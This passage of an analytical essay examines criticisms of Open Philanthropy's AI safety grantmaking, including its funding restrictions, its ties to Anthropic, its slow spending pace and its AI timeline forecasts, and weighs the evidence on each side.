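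The Future of Humanity Institute is an awkward example for Habryka. Open Phil gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and Anders Sandberg, who worked there, called Open Phil its most important funder. Much of the second grant went unspent because the university restricted hiring. The institute had closed by the time Habryka wrote, so he was speculating about a hypothetical application. He explained that he meant Open Phil as it was in 2024, and said that in 2022 it had directly or indirectly funded almost everyone he listed.

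That answers the objection, but it also limits the criticism to recent years, because if Open Phil was still supporting nearly all these people in 2022, it had not always preferred safe grantees. Another commenter described a longer history in which GiveWell and then Open Phil slowly became more adventurous, moving from American charities to global poverty, then to animals and the risk of human extinction, before seeming to reverse course. A reader of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* who had gone through about four years of grants thought that almost all the grants likely to help with superintelligence came before Karnofsky left. Both were making personal judgments about which grants were good, but they agreed with Habryka that the change was recent.

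### What happened to Lightcone

Open Phil granted Lightcone $4.5 million in 2022 and $2.96 million in 2023. The 2023 total included a $370,000 exit grant, meant to help a grantee adjust when support ends. Lightcone had therefore started losing support before Good Ventures announced its withdrawals.

Habryka says that Open Phil took six months to answer his spring 2023 funding request, and that its staff then told him they would fund only LessWrong, without having asked what Lightcone's other projects would cost. He had the impression that they considered his work on funding systems a waste of time and money. The staff seem to have doubted that the projects were worth funding, so this looks like an ordinary refusal, though a badly handled one. The donors later ended support for LessWrong, apparently against the staff's judgment, which fits the critics' complaint much better.

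Habryka argued that funders should support places like LessWrong because a growing field needs somewhere to debate and coordinate. He compared Open Phil to a manager who hires too many people and neglects the company's culture and training. Open Phil had spent millions on bringing people into AI safety, and he thought it was now badly underfunding the institutions that helped them think clearly. The argument is reasonable, but a forum's contribution to someone else's research is hard to measure, while a donor can easily see an offensive post or an unwelcome speaker.

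Withdrawing the money may not have done much to dissociate the donors from Lightcone either. One commenter observed that news articles still described Lighthaven as an effective altruist venue even though Open Phil didn't fund it.

Lightcone lost the field's largest funder but was still operating in 2026, after a public appeal for donations. It had thousands of regular readers and a venue to rent out, while a summer program for students has far fewer potential donors.

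### Policy work on the right

Habryka also claimed that Open Phil would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He attributed this to Moskovitz's support for the Democratic Party, and worried that the restriction would polarize AI policy by pushing groups away from Republicans. A reader brought up the Horizon Fellowship, which places fellows in the offices of both parties. Habryka accepted that Open Phil funded explicitly bipartisan groups, but thought Horizon would risk its grant if it became publicly associated with the right, though not if it became associated with the left.

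Muehlhauser replied in a separate post that almost all the American policy work Open Phil funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. He wrote that most people in the field leaned left, so work that reached conservatives was especially urgent, and that his team regularly recommended it to "several funders". When a reader noticed that he hadn't mentioned Good Ventures, Muehlhauser confirmed that the foundation did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy but far from what Habryka had described.

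He didn't think the restriction should affect anyone's plans much. His team had searched for years and found only a few conservative projects that met its standard, while other donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions. Open Phil's global catastrophic risks team advised more than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures and had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from them in the previous year.

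Habryka doubted that good projects were so scarce. He thought Open Phil didn't know most of the people who could do the work, partly because of its own earlier choices. He has a point, because people rarely start organizations that they expect the main funder to reject, so a search for grantees would miss projects that might otherwise have existed. But Muehlhauser was also inviting such people to apply, and Habryka didn't list any strong conservative projects that had failed for lack of money. The restriction was real but narrower than Habryka first claimed, and its effect on the field is unknown.

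The policy-minded commenter who had accused Open Phil of groupthink also accused it of trying to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risk plainly to policymakers. The commenter believed Open Phil considered the people involved too inexperienced and the possible damage too great. The commenter named no cases, but thought the blocking had become less severe and conceded that some of it may have prevented harm. A clumsy meeting with a senator can hurt other groups too, so caution is easier to justify here than in a decision about insect research.

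### Ties to Anthropic

Michael Dickens suspected that conflicts of interest, particularly ties to Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, affected Open Phil's choices. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company himself. Moskovitz was an early investor. If these ties mattered, one would expect Open Phil to avoid funding groups that attack the company or want to halt its work.

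Habryka thought Open Phil's problems went well beyond conflicts of interest. He believed Open Phil had become fairly relaxed about criticism of OpenAI after relations broke down over the board's attempt to fire Sam Altman in 2023. He wrote that criticizing Anthropic was "slightly risky", especially for a group that told the company to stop altogether, but he didn't see this as the worst effect of Open Phil's caution. He guessed that people were more likely to lose a grant for publicly criticizing Moskovitz or Good Ventures.

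The policy-minded commenter thought Open Phil was biased in the kind of work it promoted, and had steered many people toward testing AI models for dangerous abilities and toward responsible scaling policies, in which companies set their own conditions for building more powerful systems. The commenter attributed this to too much trust in the companies.

Muehlhauser wrote that the leading AI companies were creating "enormous risks to humanity" and that their precautions were inadequate. He said that several grantees regularly criticized the companies in official statements, and that he wished more would. Some also promoted regulations that nearly all the companies seemed to oppose. He later posted examples a colleague had collected. When Habryka questioned some of them, Muehlhauser acknowledged that Open Phil had never funded Future Perfect, the *Vox* section where two of the critics worked.

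Even without those two, the examples are hard to reconcile with a general ban on criticism. They are weaker evidence that Open Phil would fund groups that want Anthropic to shut down, because a funder can tolerate critics who ask for better safety tests and still avoid those who want a shutdown. Dickens identified a real conflict of interest, but nobody in these exchanges pointed to a grant that Open Phil had refused because of it.

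### The partial reopening in October 2025

According to a 1 October 2025 update to Berger's original post, Good Ventures was again willing to consider Open Phil's recommendations on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future, though only case by case for the time being. Open Phil did not consider this a huge change, because it was already directing more money from other donors.

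The reopening removed two of the critics' best examples within sixteen months. It also suggests they were right to complain about digital minds, which Moskovitz had considered valuable all along. The update did not mention the rationalist community, invertebrates or wild animals. Moskovitz later pledged money to Lightcone Commons for that platform's grants, not for the upkeep of LessWrong or Lighthaven.

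## Whether it spent too little and too late

A critic could accept every grantee Open Phil chose and still object to its pace. The argument for spending faster depends on timelines, which are estimates of how soon AI able to transform or endanger the world will arrive. It goes roughly like this:

1. Money for AI safety does most of its good before a critical period, when AI becomes so powerful that mistakes are hard to undo.
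2. That period may start within a few years.
3. Good uses for more money exist now.
4. A funder should therefore spend faster than it would on a problem that will look much the same in thirty years.

A hypothetical example shows how likely an early critical period must be to justify spending now. A funder can spend a dollar today, or invest it at 5% a year and spend about $1.28 in five years. If *p* is the chance that the critical period comes before then, and money spent after it achieves nothing, waiting achieves 1.28 × (1 − *p*) times as much on average as spending now. Spending now is therefore better if *p* is above about 22%. If hurried grants achieve only 70% as much per dollar, *p* must be above about 45%.

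Investment returns also matter a lot. At 20% growth a year, the threshold is about 60% even if haste has no downside. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a lot of their wealth tied to AI, so their money could grow very quickly or crash. A commenter on Chen's questions thought a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled.

The example also leaves out the time organizations need to hire and plan. Coefficient Giving now cites this as a reason money is worth more today than in two years. It expects a wave of new donors and wants groups to be large enough to use the money well when it arrives. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* makes a similar case for committing money early.

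A much more detailed model, posted on the EA Forum in 2022, assumed that a single funder controlled all AI safety money and decided each year how much to spend on research and on influence over AI development. Both kinds of spending had diminishing returns, and unspent money earned interest. Under the best schedules, the funder spent between 5% and 35% of its capital each year, while the modelers thought the community was spending 3% at most. If advanced AI was likely by 2030 and hard to make safe, the best rate was about 35%. With a median arrival date of 2050 and the same difficulty, it was still about 6.5%.

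The best schedule usually did only 5 to 15% better than spending each year's investment growth, a smaller gain than those rates suggest. One reader found mistakes that seemed large enough to make the numbers unreliable, and another suspected that the model left out the harm from looking wasteful. The modelers had also counted FTX among the available funders. The 35% shouldn't be taken literally, but the direction of the result didn't depend on very short timelines.

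### What Open Phil spent

Open Phil's spending on AI rose for years, stalled, and then rose much faster. *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants*, an analysis of 107 grants, found that the annual total grew by about $9 million a year on average from 2015 to 2021. The wider portfolio on global catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022. Open Phil's assets then fell, and it paused new commitments. It lifted the pause early in 2023, but Berger wrote a year later that grantmaking in this area "hasn't increased much yet", because the expansion had so far gone mostly into hiring.

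Technical research seems to have lost ground in those years. A LessWrong user who went through the grants database counted $28 million of technical grants in 2024, down from a peak in 2022. About 68% of this went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do. Funding for all other technical work had fallen by about 80%. The database is incomplete, and Open Phil later put its 2024 technical grants at $46 million. But even if the missing $18 million all went to that other work, its funding would have fallen by about 40%.

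These are the funder's own figures for the period that followed, in millions of dollars. The technical figures come from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and the broader totals from its September 2026 update.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | 46 | 157 | not given |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 expected |

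If both rows use the same accounting, security and fieldbuilding together received about $122 million in 2024 and $194 million in 2025. Fieldbuilding includes the training programs that bring new people into AI safety, so Open Phil was probably spending considerably more on talent than on research in 2024. Neither row lists policy grants. The funder bulletin's estimate of $400 million for all AI safety in 2025 would leave around $50 million for policy if the two sources count grants the same way.

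In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this portfolio, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Outsiders underestimated how fast Open Phil was spending. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* credits it with $63.6 million for 2024, well under half of Open Phil's own total. Berger explained that the public database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Even without outsiders' figures, it is clear that spending on technical research more than tripled in one year, which raises the question of why it was so low the year before.

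Open Phil's plans in early 2024 were also modest. It aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks "over the next few years" without lowering its standard for grants. It also estimated that the supply of grants that met that standard had been growing by about 50% a year, though perhaps more slowly recently. At 50% a year, the supply would double in less than two years, so Open Phil could have carried out its plan and still fallen further behind it.

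### Too few staff or too few proposals

A commenter on the EA Forum called these plans "far too conservative". The commenter guessed that Open Phil had spent at most $150 million on AI risk in the past year, so doubling it would mean at most $300 million, under 2% of the more than $20 billion that Open Phil could in principle spend. At the time, many of the people who had thought hardest about AI timelines had median estimates of less than ten years. Open Phil replied that its main limit was staff, and that it still couldn't find enough qualified candidates. Another reader pointed out that a funder can also give away more dollars per hour of staff time.

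In late 2024, Favaloro agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back technical grants for the past year or two. But he added that his colleagues had looked for opportunities they were missing and were surprised to find so few excellent, "shovel-ready" ones. These statements are in tension, because a shortage of grantmakers should leave a backlog of good proposals for new staff to approve.

Both can be true if grantmakers help to create proposals. *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, a 2023 LessWrong post, includes a comment along these lines by its compiler, Akash. People had dismissed many grants by the FTX Future Fund's regrantors, individuals who gave away its money, because they thought an established funder would have paid anyway. Akash answered that many of those grantees would never have thought to apply.

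Open Phil's next step provides a rough test of whether it could have spent more sooner. In early 2025, with a new technical team in place, it issued *A Call for AI Safety Research*, with a list of research topics and about $40 million to spend over five months. The call helped raise Open Phil's total for technical safety grants that year to $157 million, across more than 200 grants. With a public call and a few more staff, Open Phil found plenty of work it wanted to fund. Some of that work could not have been done in 2023, because researchers needed more capable AI systems to experiment on, but it's hard to believe that this was true of all of it.

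Berger mostly treated the shortage of staff as a mistake rather than an excuse for the delay. The staff responsible for catastrophic risks had only doubled while grants grew sevenfold. He thought Open Phil had hired too slowly and had given too few people the chance to lead. He almost missed hiring Howie Lempel, who went on to run the whole catastrophic risks team; he knew Lempel might be available only because Muehlhauser told him. In Open Phil's defense, few people had professional experience in a field that other funders had neglected, and a later search for a senior technical grantmaker failed.

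A year later, Berger wrote more bluntly that Open Phil's rate of spending on technical research had been "too slow" and that it was now catching up. Besides the trouble with hiring, he said that earlier technical grants had been disappointing and that Open Phil hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as better AI made the research more useful. For years, nobody had been clearly responsible for work on protecting AI companies' models from theft, though Open Phil had also recognized early that this was important. More grantmakers would have helped with the theft problem, but not necessarily with technical research if their managers still thought it a poor investment.

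Some of the later changes required few new staff. By September 2026, Coefficient Giving had shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved an initial $10 million for a mathematicians' institute on AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. It also gave $160 million to Resolution, a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. A grant of that size takes far less staff time per dollar than hundreds of small grants.

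Open Phil could have simplified its approvals in 2023 and tried paying staff more. The 2026 letter describes candidates who could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies, and says that Coefficient was considering higher pay. Open Phil probably could not have made many $160 million grants in 2023, since few groups could have used so much. It did have a staff shortage, but it was mostly to blame for that, because it had billions of dollars and several years' warning.

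### Whether long timelines steered the money

Yudkowsky thinks the problem was more fundamental than hiring. In his December 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he argued that Open Phil and its allies put AI too far in the future and underestimated the chance that it would end in disaster, and that these beliefs determined the funding. He asked people with inside knowledge to refute him.

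His main example was a 2020 forecast by Cotra. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with the methods of the time, using several comparisons with biology, including the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime and the computation in all animal brains over evolution. Her central estimates ranged from about 10²⁸ operations for the lifetime comparison to about 10⁴¹ for evolution. She assumed that better methods would halve these requirements every two to three and a half years, and she projected how much computation someone would be willing to buy. In her model, transformative AI arrives when that amount reaches the amount required. After weighing the comparisons, she got a median of 2050.

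Replying to Cotra's report in 2021, Yudkowsky argued that engineers don't build things the way nature does, so her biological numbers had no clear bearing on when transformative AI would arrive. He later summed up his answer as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false", adding that if she insisted on a direction, her timelines were too long. He believes the reply had almost no effect on Open Phil. He also objected to a report by Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. He says Open Phil staff had told him that MIRI would have to address the views in these two reports if it wanted funding.

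A researcher who had worked at a group Open Phil funded agreed that a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin fairly summarized Open Phil's views around 2020. But the researcher didn't think those views had much effect on technical grants, because people usually aim their work at scenarios where AI comes early, which are easier to influence. Open Phil staff had once refused to tell the researcher their view on a question because they feared grantees would adapt their own views to please the funder.

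Another commenter thought that most of Open Phil's AI safety money was meant for futures with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. The commenter cited a 2016 essay in which Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more and called this an important reason for giving the field such high priority.

Yudkowsky had said in advance that conceding a 10% chance would not impress him. He compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance of trouble within the week while someone else tries to fill the lifeboats. He suspected that grants made "just in case" led to papers that did more harm than good, because researchers know what their funder wants to hear. Other commenters partly supported him. One remembered a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Phil took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy,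 because they feared that others would rush to build AI. Another recalled that Open Phil had considered giving MIRI between $0.5 million and $1.5 million and chose the lowest amount, partly for the signal it would send.

The replies deal better with what Open Phil funded than with how fast it spent. In the invented example, suppose the critical period is equally likely to start in any year. With a 30-year median, it has about an 11% chance of starting within five years, so the funder should wait. With a 10-year median, the chance is about 29%, enough to favor spending now unless haste makes the grants much worse. A funder with a 30-year median could therefore choose all its projects with early AI in mind and still spend too slowly.

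By late 2026, Cotra's 2050 median looks far too late. The head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years and wrote that people who took short timelines seriously are "looking increasingly correct". In December 2025, one of Yudkowsky's critics argued that Yudkowsky's own forecasts were little better, since a bet and a joking post implied that AI would kill everyone by about 2028 to 2030. The critic calculated that Cotra's forecast would be closer if AI capable of killing everyone arrived after 2037, and gave that a 45% chance, which now seems generous to Cotra. Kokotajlo had put his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of around 2030, which Yudkowsky took as a sign that people were choosing inputs to match their intuitions.

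Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, but his claim that the error controlled the funding is only partly supported. The best evidence for that claim is the 2026 letter, which came a few months after his post. In it, Berger wrote that he had at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed, and that he had begun each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow. He was in sole charge from July 2023, so his account covers the period when technical funding lagged. The letter doesn't show that he refused grants because of these views, and the reasons he gave in 2025 were about staff and the value of past research.

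### The danger of lowering the bar

Spending faster usually means accepting some applications that a funder would otherwise reject. In the 2023 discussion, Kat Woods of the nonprofit Nonlinear promoted a network that would show each application to more than 50 funders. Zabel replied that many rejected applications seemed harmful to her, and that if those applicants asked enough funders, one would eventually say yes. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. If each of 50 funders independently has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is about a 92% chance that at least one will fund it.

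Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, asked for examples of good projects that had recently failed to get money. He thought much of what existing funders were already rejecting was harmful or had little promise. Woods said that many groups got only part of what they needed, and that informed people rarely agreed on which projects did harm. Funders in her network could also warn each other about harmful projects. Two other participants thought people had used the danger of harmful grants to justify leaving decisions to a small group around Open Phil.

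Open Phil helped pay for Wytham Abbey when money seemed plentiful and FTX was making huge commitments. The building became a symbol of hypocrisy and embarrassed people who had nothing to do with it. Berger regretted not objecting, but he also argued that if a funder's past grants all still look good after half the expected money disappears, it wasn't spending aggressively enough. He later wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped in policy, since the first version of a California bill had turned some thoughtful people against regulation.

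These are good reasons to be careful with unfamiliar policy projects and conspicuous purchases, but weaker reasons to hold back money from groups a funder already trusts. Thomas Larsen, a grant evaluator at EA Funds, suggested lowering the bar for grants, giving the Center for AI Safety more money, paying independent researchers about $150,000 a year and starting another group to test AI systems. He thought $1 billion a year was reasonable with $10 billion available and ten years left, and guessed that the field was then spending $100 million to $200 million a year. Coefficient Giving expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, three years after his suggestion. Part of the increase is for established grantees, including more than $70 million over two years for Redwood.

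Larsen wanted more of roughly the kind of work that Open Phil already supported, but Habryka doesn't. In a comment on the 2025 podcast episode, he wrote that he thought the overall effect of Open Phil's actions was bad and, with much less confidence, that it was bad even after allowing for Good Ventures' restrictions. He guessed that an Open Phil still run by Karnofsky would probably have been good for the world. If he is right about the portfolio, slow spending in 2023 and 2024 limited the damage, and the billion dollars planned for 2026 could make things worse unless the choice of grants has improved too.
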